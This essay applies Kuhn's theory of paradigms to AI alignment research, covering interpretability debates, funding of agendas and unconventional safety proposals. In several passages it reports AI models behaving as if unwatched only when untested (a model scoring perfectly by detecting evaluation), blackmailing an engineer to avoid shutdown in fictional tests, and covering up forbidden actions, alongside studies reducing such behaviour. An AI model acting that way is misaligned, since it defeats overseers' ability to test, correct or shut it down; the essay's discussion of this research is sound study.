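The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa thinks many people who use the word "pre-paradigmatic" have misunderstood Kuhn. John Wentworth had advised researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field to put a lot of effort into explaining their concepts and plans, so that a shared paradigm could eventually form. Kwa objects that for a paradigm to form, one school has to solve a problem that its rivals also consider important. He doesn't think one forms by ideas spreading until everyone holds some average of them. He therefore thinks researchers should find out which problems the other schools want solved, and try to solve them with their own school's methods.

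Kwa's reading fits Kuhn's history better, because Franklin's theory of electricity spread by explaining the Leyden jar. But alignment researchers also disagree about which results should impress them. Someone who stops a current model from flattering its users has solved a real problem, but Nate Soares thinks most current work misses the central difficulty and probably wouldn't count this as progress on it.

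Some people on LessWrong doubt that the field should aim to become paradigmatic. They would rather it be able to adopt a paradigm, notice when it is failing and replace it, since a field that settles early on a bad paradigm may lose years it can't spare. Such a field would need good shared ways of judging research, such as journals and detailed reviews. Sceptics answer that ranking research publicly makes it easier to follow the crowd than to form an opinion. Kuhn might have thought both goals too ambitious, because he did not believe that anyone could make a field mature by requiring its members to agree.

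### The field against Kuhn's criteria

A paradigm starts with an exemplary achievement, and the best candidate in alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the method is useful because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. It helped turn programs that merely continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, and it left other researchers plenty to do, so it is both striking and open-ended, as Kuhn required. But even people who use it expect it to fail when models do work that humans cannot judge, and they disagree about whether any extension will help.

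Parts of the field do have agreed puzzles. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a joint list for that subfield, drawn up by researchers from competing AI companies, small non-profits and universities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Their AI agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on a single processor, checked the scores and tried again. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours.

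Problems that an agent can work through like this are puzzles in Kuhn's sense, with a likely solution and a rule for recognising it. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly for that reason. They contrast them with tasks where no objective benchmark can be used to tell whether a fix works, such as supervising a model whose work people cannot check. Critics who speak of streetlighting usually have the second kind of task in mind.

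Training is less uniform in alignment research than in the sciences Kuhn described. Physics students everywhere work through the same problems about pendulums and inclined planes, whereas people come to alignment from machine learning, mathematics or philosophy, and many learn the subject by joining an experienced researcher's project for a few months. Chen and colleagues did their study during a fellowship of this kind at Anthropic. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge in science, describes Kuhn's exemplars as passed on through apprenticeship. Short fellowships may therefore pass them on very well, but an apprentice in interpretability learns different exemplars from an apprentice in agent foundations, which tends to produce separate schools.

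Researchers agree least about what would count as a solution. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks exist for common failures. While a bad score shows that something is wrong with a model, a good score has several possible explanations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored a perfect 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour because it detected that it was being tested.

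Some researchers want to write down the missing standards. Navaie discusses a series of LessWrong posts in which Nora Ammann asks what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress. Ammann deliberately did not set norms, so Navaie proposes some, including that researchers register their plans in advance and match their claims to their evidence. The rules are sensible, but Kuhn observed that scientists mostly argue about rules before they have a paradigm or when they are losing one. Scientists who share a paradigm rarely need to state what a good solution looks like.

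### Mechanistic interpretability and its crises

One part of alignment research may have had a paradigm all along. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that people who study the inner workings of neural networks inherited almost all their ideas from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with simple networks. These ideas include the assumptions that a network represents things and that a representation can be spread across many neurons. They also inherited methods. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what cells in the visual system do by finding the images that excited them most, and interpretability researchers do much the same with artificial neurons. The idea of what counts as a publishable result carried over as well. Neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and AI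 researchers later reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

Sharkey sees smaller paradigms, or "waves", within this one. This largely fits with Kuhn, who allowed in his 1969 postscript that a revolution might matter only to a community of fewer than 25 people. In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers only had to show that a network contained some understandable structure. The problem was that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

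The second wave began in 2022 with an explanation called superposition. A layer of n neurons can represent many more than n features if each feature corresponds to a direction in n-dimensional space and the directions are almost at right angles to one another. A single neuron then contributes to many features, and looking at it alone is misleading. To recover the features, researchers train a second model that rewrites the layer's activity a as

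a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ,

where m can be much larger than n, each direction dᵢ should stand for one feature, and for any given input most of the coefficients cᵢ are zero. This is sparse coding, which neuroscientists had been using since the 1990s.

The second wave brought its own anomalies. If the researcher allows more directions, one feature may split into several, and there seems to be no natural stopping point. A general feature may fail to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "feature", the field's basic unit. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported poor results from using these features for practical tasks, and Sharkey thinks this pushed the second wave into crisis. Sharkey's own team had an alternative, parameter decomposition, which splits up the network's weights instead of its activity. The pieces must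 add up to the original network, they should be simple, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. Sharkey did not claim that this was already the third wave.

Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, replied that splitting up weights sounded rather like splitting up activity, and rewrote several of Sharkey's paragraphs to show how little had to change. Shai also suspected that people who call the subfield pre-paradigmatic just mean it has no good paradigm, and asked what anyone should do differently if Sharkey was right. Sharkey admitted that the dispute might not affect anyone's work much, and that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic.

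The LessWrong user TsviBT accepted the correction but wanted a replacement word. TsviBT argued that researchers still need a name for areas with no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter, because such areas share features and call for a particular way of working. Another commenter thought "lacks good paradigms" already said this. The dispute is partly about wording, but it matters for anyone who blames a paradigm for their neglect, because a bad paradigm can exclude people as effectively as a good one, while a field without a paradigm cannot exclude anyone in the way Kuhn described. One comment under the post suggests that interpretability does exclude people. The commenter asks why the community mostly ignores the large literature on explainable machine learning, which had discussed some of the same failures earlier.

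The second wave has since lost support in a way that is odd on Kuhn's account, which holds that scientists do not give up a framework until they have another to work in. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and now concentrates on detecting and explaining misbehaviour. Both teams changed the question without adopting a new theory of what networks are made of, as engineers may do when a theory is slow to produce results.

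Others have attacked the evidence behind the second wave. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata says that the best-known example of superposition was a mistake. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. But no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the right kind. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata therefore wants "rapid normal science" on the neurons themselves. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) also doubts that superposition is a useful concept in practice, but still expects something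 like it in another part of language models.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models. Specialists are arguing about fundamentals, which looks like a Kuhnian crisis. The dispute also shows that a paradigm in one subfield does not control the rest of alignment research. Interpretability researchers can overlook a rival account of neurons without deciding what happens to a theory of agency.

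### Candidates for a paradigm of the whole field

Deep learning is the most plausible large paradigm close to alignment research. It has famous achievements, such as the 2012 image-recognition network, along with textbooks, standard exercises and widely accepted benchmarks. Most alignment researchers learned it first and study systems built with it. It could therefore exclude safety proposals that require a different kind of AI, since few people have the skills to develop them and AI companies have little use for them. But deep learning's achievements are in capability, and it provides no standard for deciding whether a capable system is safe. It therefore cannot explain why alignment researchers prefer one safety method for language models to another.

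Experimental work on current language models comes closer to having a paradigm. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) traces this work to an essay that Paul Christiano published in November 2016. Christiano thought that developers might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers already knew roughly what kind of system they would have to align, and had no excuse to wait for a better theory. Morgan S writes that most of the field came to reason like this, "even if people forgot the original arguments". Kuhn similarly said that scientists can do excellent work in a framework even if they state its foundations badly.

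This work has methods, shared puzzles and most of the money, and its researchers can pass over a proposal simply because nobody knows what experiment to run on it. But it lacks an achievement that its opponents recognise. Mainstream researchers still debate the theorists who think present methods will fail on much more capable systems, so those theorists have not become like Nollet, the last of his sect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) says that most current models are "pretty well aligned" and then explains why future ones remain very worrying. A physicist describing the successes of a paradigm would not normally add that the main problem is still unsolved.

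The older theoretical tradition of the online forums has a better claim to being a paradigm than its budget suggests. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied much of the vocabulary that experimenters now use, including the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Newcomers who do not know this vocabulary may struggle to find readers on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. But the tradition consists mainly of arguments and warnings. It has few solved problems that could teach a student how to solve the next one, and Dovetail's researchers, who work in it, say they are still looking for definitions.

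None of the three is a paradigm for alignment in the way Newton's mechanics was for astronomy, but a proposal can still conflict with all of them at once. If it needs a new architecture, offers no experiment and uses none of the forums' concepts, engineers, experimenters and theorists may each set it aside for their own reasons, without sharing a framework that requires it.

### Who works with whom, and what counts as safety

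Researchers on AI ethics, who study present harms such as bias and unfair decisions, often work apart from those on AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them for relevance, first with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and then with a language model. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two of these papers.

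Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations are within safety or within ethics, compared with about half if co-authors were paired at random. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels are shuffled at random.

The separation between safety and ethics researchers is real, but the headline figure overstates it. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had work on both sides. The study reports in-group collaboration of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These figures yield 83.1 per cent overall if every author in the calculation belongs to only one side, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. They also stress that the best-connected 1 per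 cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides. The figure is still 53 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so the network's dependence on a few people is mostly unrelated to the divide.

People write with colleagues in their own department, so co-authorship does not show that they rejected anyone else's work. The study also leaves out forum posts and company reports, where a lot of alignment research appears. But the two groups do test systems differently. Safety researchers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, while ethics researchers audit a system's effects on the people it is used on. This fits Kuhn's account of a field before it has a paradigm, when rival schools disagree about what counts as a good result.

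Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the way the field is defined can also exclude work. Most researchers would say that AI safety aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the manifest concept, and distinguish it from the operative concept, which people actually use to decide whether a piece of work belongs. The operative concept is often narrower. Some organisations write as if AI safety were only about catastrophes caused by future systems, which marginalises bias, privacy and misinformation. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs only if it uses engineering methods such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

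Their evidence consists largely of definitions and mission statements, and does not show how often reviewers or funders rejected work because of them. But it shows that the field has no single boundary. The engineering definition would exclude Bostrom's theoretical arguments about catastrophe, which are central to the definition based on catastrophic risk. An outsider might satisfy researchers who use one definition but not those who use the other, which is more typical of competing schools than of a science with a paradigm.

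### Anomalies that researchers go looking for

Kuhn's scientists put anomalies aside to get on with their work. Alignment researchers seem to do the opposite, since much of their work is finding and publishing misbehaviour. Lindsey describes Anthropic's public investigations of incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. A company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about such incidents, so disclosing them counts in the field's favour.

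But misbehaviour is usually not an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, because alignment researchers expect it. A model that deceives its overseers confirms what the field has warned of for years, and nobody has to give up a concept to accept the finding. An anomaly is a result that the accepted way of working leads researchers not to expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was one, and researchers investigated it rather than accepting it as a success. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now discusses models' awareness of being tested as a limit on what its tests can show.

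Good behaviour from models may be an anomaly for the older theorists. If they expected any capable system to pursue alien goals, they need to explain a model that Hubinger would consider trusting with the future about as readily as an average person. They can reply that the danger begins at higher levels of capability, just as the phlogiston chemists could reply that phlogiston had negative weight. The theorists may well be right. Even so, the same result can support one school's theory and be an anomaly for another, and a field that publishes every failure could still neglect other kinds of evidence, such as good behaviour.

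Another difference is that alignment researchers want to make something, and soon. Their choice of safety method affects what kinds of AI get built, whereas a physicist's theory does not alter the laws of nature. Designs can also coexist more easily than theories can. An engineer may combine two methods without deciding which gives the truer account of intelligence, so a proposal from another framework could be useful even to people who reject that framework. But a deadline puts slow ideas at a disadvantage. Alignment researchers do not think they have the sixty years that astronomers waited, with little loss, for someone to correct the calculation of the moon's orbit.

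In Kuhn's history, scientists notice that a paradigm is failing and, after a period of crisis, replace it. This requires that they survive the failure and can study it. The most serious difference in alignment research is that if a very capable system escaped human control, there might be no next generation of researchers to adopt a better paradigm. Two theories might also make the same predictions about every existing model and differ only about systems nobody has built, in which case no present experiment can decide between them.

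How much this matters depends on whether failures arrive gradually. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* finds that fewer researchers now believe alignment has to work the first time. It quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because progress has been smooth and no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on the case for theoretical work, is more pessimistic. Even optimists expect methods for monitoring and control to fail at some point, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. The essay argues that different methods will probably fail together, perhaps before AI systems become broadly superhuman. The field can correct itself roughly as Kuhn described if Garriga-Alonso is right, but if the essay is right, researchers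 have to develop rivals to the present methods before there is evidence for them.

### The demand for results on current models

Feyerabend's objection applies even to a field of competing schools with no shared paradigm. He complained that the consistency condition favours whichever theory came first, and any other rule that protects the established theory would do the same harm. In alignment research, the obvious candidate for such a rule is the demand that a proposal show results on current models. No institution imposes this demand on everybody, and the new Alignment Journal gives priority to foundational work, but it fairly summarises what many experimenters want. OpenAI writes that "we cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it", and Google DeepMind's interpretability team made measurable feedback part of its new strategy.

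The demand is milder than the consistency condition because a newcomer can meet it without agreeing with anybody. Someone with a very strange theory could do so by making a model behave better. The demand is still biased, though less directly, because some proposals fail it on account of when they arrived and what they are about. Methods designed for current language models can always be tested on them, but a plan for a different kind of system cannot be tested until somebody pays to build one, and a theory about much more capable systems may make no prediction about present ones.

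Feyerabend also thought that people can learn what to measure from a rival theory, as they did from the kinetic theory in the case of Brownian motion. A reasonable example in alignment is Bostrom's 2014 description of a system that behaves well while it is weak and watched, and stops when it no longer has to. Nobody could have demonstrated this on the models of the time, so a strict demand for results would have discouraged the theory. Yet anyone who has it in mind will be suspicious of a perfect score on a safety test, such as the 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they might otherwise have taken as good news.

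There is still a strong case for demanding results. Schools that share no concepts can all understand a result, so outsiders can be heard without first converting their judges. Demanding results also relies less on judges' taste, which may not be very good. Chen and colleagues found that their automated researchers did no better when they started from ideas supplied by experienced humans. That was on narrow tasks with quick feedback, and experts might be better at choosing long-term directions, but they have had few chances to find out whether they are. Plausible explanations can also be wrong even when they come with data. If Cammarata is right, a subfield spent years on methods inspired partly by a misread circuit in one image network. Untested theories are unlikely to have a better record.

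The demand is therefore sound for claims about current models, or about methods that someone wants to use on them next year. It is a poor test of the claim that current methods will fail later, because people who make that claim already accept that the methods work today. That claim needs a different check, such as a proof, a small artificial system that shows the predicted failure, or a forecast of where present methods will break first. Researchers took parameter decomposition seriously on roughly these terms. It contradicted the second wave's view of what networks are made of and did not yet work reliably at scale in 2025, but it offered answers to difficulties that other interpretability researchers already recognised. Sharkey had also helped to introduce the sparse coding methods that parameter decomposition was meant to replace, an advantage few outsiders have.

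## Which unconventional proposals were ignored, and which were taken up?

Lee Sharkey's standing among interpretability researchers helped persuade others to consider parameter decomposition. Comparing it with seven other proposals suggests what else may matter. Few people work on agent foundations, a training method called self-other overlap, or brain-like AGI safety (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most tasks). Singular learning theory, which comes from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, has a modest following. Three ideas that once seemed odd to most machine-learning researchers are now part of mainstream alignment work: mechanistic interpretability, training on stories about well-behaved AIs, and the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe.

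The seven proposals are a deliberate mix of successes and failures, not a random sample. Each has named advocates and a public record of what happened to it. Outsiders' proposals that nobody read have no such record, so we can learn little about them from this comparison. The belief about catastrophe is a reason to do alignment research rather than a way of doing it, but it is included because its rejection is the best documented.

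### How many people work on each

The broadest catalogue of research agendas is still the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. Its compilers collected more than 2,000 links, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025, and kept about a third of them. They also guessed how many people work full-time on most of the agendas:

| Agenda | Outputs in the year | Estimated full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
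| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 |
| Learning dynamics, including singular learning theory | 14 | 10–50 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| "Neglected approaches", including self-other overlap | 3 | 15 |
| Effects of stories about AI on AI | 4 | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 6 | 1–5 |
| Agent foundations | 10 | no estimate |

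These numbers are loose guesses. The top of the range for control is ten times the bottom, and one person can count under several agendas. Another estimate from 2025 put the entire field at about 600 full-time technical researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the review's figure of more than 500 for adjusting models through training alone. The numbers are still good enough to show that a hundred people or more work on interpretability and only a handful on brain-like AGI safety. They also suggest that the small agendas have few outputs because they have few people, since brain-like AGI safety produced at least one output per person and reverse engineering at most one for every three people.

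### Theories with nothing to run

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, developed much of agent foundations. They wanted to know how a very capable agent could reason reliably about itself and other agents, and thought that aligning one without this knowledge would be reckless.

One of the neatest results, which Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2014, concerns two programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each program can read the other's code, and it cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. One might expect them to wait for each other for ever. Let A mean that the first program cooperates, B that the second does, and □X that there is a proof of X. The programs' code guarantees that

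A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

A proof that both programs cooperate would contain a proof of A and a proof of B, so by these two rules both would cooperate. The programs can carry out this reasoning themselves, so they can prove that □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, any system that can prove □X → X can also prove X. The programs can therefore prove that both will cooperate, so both cooperate.

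Anyone with the training can check the proof, but engineers cannot learn from it how to train a model. Language models do not make decisions by searching for proofs about each other's code. Sceptics also doubt that intelligence is simple enough to have laws like those of physics. Supporters reply that motion looked just as messy before Newton, and that very few people have seriously looked for such laws.

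MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, when it decided that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time and turned to warning the public and governments. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) describes losing much of the year's research time to the closure, grant applications and job-hunting, and then setting up a page for small donations. Several former MIRI researchers applied for money through a new network called AFFINE, but a commenter under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the network received only relatively small amounts. Opinions of the team's record differ. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* about why donors should choose MIRI over other groups, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency.

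The subject survives on a small scale. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March 2026, the third in its series. A related programme, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents, has three people, and its funders include Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute. So the theorists still have some support, and the organisation that stopped funding most of their work understood it better than anyone.

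Brain-like AGI safety is largely the work of Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, who thinks developers may eventually build AI that learns roughly as a brain does. In his account, older parts of the human brain, such as the hypothalamus, supply a fixed reward signal for things like food or company, and the rest of the brain learns from experience which situations and plans lead to reward. How kind people are therefore depends partly on the rewards evolution gave them. Byrnes wants to find the circuits behind our social instincts and work out how to give an AI something similar.

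Even a good reward signal may teach the wrong values. Many sets of values fit the same history of rewards, and a learner can credit a reward to the wrong cause, much as someone may blame an illness on the last thing they ate. Byrnes therefore expects the learner's values to differ from its reward signal by default.

Neuroscientists can test Byrnes's claims about the brain, but nobody can yet test the safety plan, because it depends on what the *Shallow review* calls a "yet-to-be-invented" form of reinforcement learning. The main objection is that language models already seem to learn a good deal of moral judgement from human writing and later training, so AI may not need built-in social instincts. This evidence matters less if Byrnes is right that a different kind of AI will replace language models.

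Other researchers read Byrnes, and the *Shallow review* and AE Studio both thank him for comments on their drafts. Few have joined him, though, and the review lists Astera as the only funder. Researchers who expect language models to become dangerous within a few years have an obvious reason to work on those first, even if they find his arguments good.

### Looking inside networks

Mechanistic interpretability is now one of the biggest AI safety agendas, but its founders also once complained about reviewers. In "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying the neurons of an artificial network one at a time, as biologists study cells. They described interpretability as pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense. Machine-learning researchers wanted benchmark scores and specialists in human-computer interaction wanted user studies, but neither suited this kind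 of work. They published the article in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had helped to found.

In 2021 Olah became a co-founder of Anthropic, which has paid for a large interpretability team ever since. In its best-known demonstration, in May 2024, the team found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model's answers constantly mentioned the bridge and even described the model as the bridge. This was good evidence that researchers can find at least some of a large model's concepts and use them to change its behaviour.

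The main objection is that finding some concepts in a network does not mean researchers would notice a plan to deceive them. Researchers also disagree about what the basic units of a network are, as the dispute over superposition shows. Many have turned to the more modest, practical work catalogued in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). By the end of 2026 the agenda still had its funding and people, but they had partly given up its original aim.

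Singular learning theory had a less promising start, because it relies on algebraic geometry, which few machine-learning researchers have studied. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing it in the late 1990s. Classical statistics assumes that each setting of a model's parameters produces different behaviour. In a neural network, many different settings produce the same behaviour, and Watanabe worked out how this affects learning. For an ideal learner that has seen n examples, the score of a solution is approximately

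F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the solution's average error on the examples and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution effectively is. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F. The coefficient is lower when the weights can vary more without affecting the behaviour.

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 40. With 10,000 examples, F is about 1,192 for the simple solution and 1,368 for the complex one, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples, F is about 11,115 for the simple solution and 10,461 for the complex one, so the learner prefers the complex one. It switches at roughly 31,000 examples, perhaps quite suddenly. If a model learned to deceive people through a similar switch, researchers who tracked λ might notice a change that did not yet show in the model's behaviour.

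Daniel Murfet, an Australian mathematician, brought the theory to alignment researchers, and in 2023 Jesse Hoogland and others founded a research group called Timaeus to develop it. In 2024 they trained a small language model of about three million parameters and estimated λ as it learned. The estimates helped them divide training into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow one another, then common phrases, and later how to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

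One problem is that the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by making many small corrections. The alignment researcher Joar Skalse has objected that even if learning favours solutions with a low λ, the theory does not explain why those solutions should work on new examples. Researchers also cannot tell from a change in λ alone what the model has learned. Still, the theory gives them a number they can estimate for a real network, which agent foundations rarely does. It also has a small following, mostly supported by philanthropic funds, which suggests that unfamiliar mathematics is not enough to get a proposal ignored. But its advocates had to turn the mathematics into experiments, and they started from a finished theory.

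### Good role models and overlapping selves

Language models learn by predicting human writing, which includes many stories about AIs that lie to people or rebel. For some years people on online forums have worried that models might imitate the AIs in these stories. In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that even alignment researchers' writing about misbehaving AI might be making models worse. The obvious remedy is to give models better stories. At the end of 2025, the *Shallow review* counted between one and ten people working on how such writing affects models, with uncertain funding.

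Anthropic was already using a version of this remedy, as *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) later explained. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so they had little guidance on acting on their own with access to email and other tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models took the test for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

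The researchers therefore had AI models write documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave) and stories about AIs that live up to it. Some stories described a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. None was specifically about blackmail. With a large set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. The benefits of this kind of training persisted after later reinforcement learning.

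They also compared several sets of example conversations. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in tests of three fictional scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
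| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice was the most impressive, because it worked with very little data and the advice looked nothing like the tests. The model trained on it also did best on a broader audit. Training on scenarios like the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

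Kutasov and colleagues applied these methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards. They do not know exactly why the stories work, and say that any stories about kind AIs might work as well. They also did most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". So Anthropic has adopted the method, but nobody has shown that it will keep far more capable systems safe. The people on the forums who had worried about the stories did not particularly benefit, because a company can use an idea without hiring or funding anyone who proposed it.

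Self-other overlap is also a way to retrain a model with little compute, and its first results were at least as striking. It comes from AE Studio, a software consultancy that began in 2016 with a plan to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces. The company had about 150 staff by December 2023, when it announced its alignment programme. The agenda listed ten ideas, including training AI with signals from human brains and lobbying governments to pay for alignment research. AE Studio described them as first guesses, many of which might prove "ill-conceived", and promised small prizes for other people's neglected ideas.

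The first idea on the list was to work out what makes humans considerate and build it into AI. AE Studio suspected that others had neglected this idea because they confused learning from the brain with assuming that AI will resemble a brain. Neuroscientists have found that some of the same brain activity occurs when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. The hope is that an AI will find it harder to deceive others if it represents them much as it represents itself.

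Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio tested this in 2024. They gave a model pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else. If s₁, s₂, …, s_d are the activities of d units inside the network for the first prompt and o₁, o₂, …, o_d those for the second, training reduces

[(s₁ − o₁)² + (s₂ − o₂)² + … + (s_d − o_d)²] / d.

In the main test, a would-be burglar asks the model which of two rooms to enter, one containing a valuable item and the other a cheap one. The model counts as deceptive if it recommends the room with the cheap item. Training reduced deceptive answers from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 100 to 9.3 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 100 to 2.7 per cent in a 78-billion-parameter model called CalmeRys. The models' general abilities declined little or not at all.

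Many people would lie to a burglar too, so it is debatable whether the trained models behaved better. A bigger objection is that the training may have taught the models to answer as though they wanted the valuable item themselves, without making them more honest in general. Anthropic's experience with training models on scenarios similar to its own tests is a reason to take this objection seriously. An AI also has to distinguish itself from its users to be useful, and nobody knows how much overlap it can have and still be useful.

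The idea did get attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is not known for praising alignment proposals, called it "not obviously stupid on a very quick skim". AE Studio could also fund the work on its own, without persuading a grant committee. But none of the leading developers has announced that it trains its models this way. The two methods differ in the quality of their evidence and who developed them. Anthropic could run broad audits on its own models before and after training, while Carauleanu and colleagues relied mainly on one kind of scenario in models anyone can download. Either difference could explain why only one method reached a product.

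AE Studio also surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers in 2024, and few of them thought the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. This is a reason to explore more approaches, though it is not evidence for any particular one.

### A paper that was "too speculative"

Machine-learning researchers used to dismiss the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe, at least in public. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Private opinion was more divided by 2022, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 738 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. Only about one in six of those invited responded, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

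In the same year Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made the case in terms familiar to machine-learning researchers. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* (Ngo, 2022) defines a system's goals as the outcomes it consistently represents as having high value, which may differ from what its developers rewarded. Ngo turned the report into a paper with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann.

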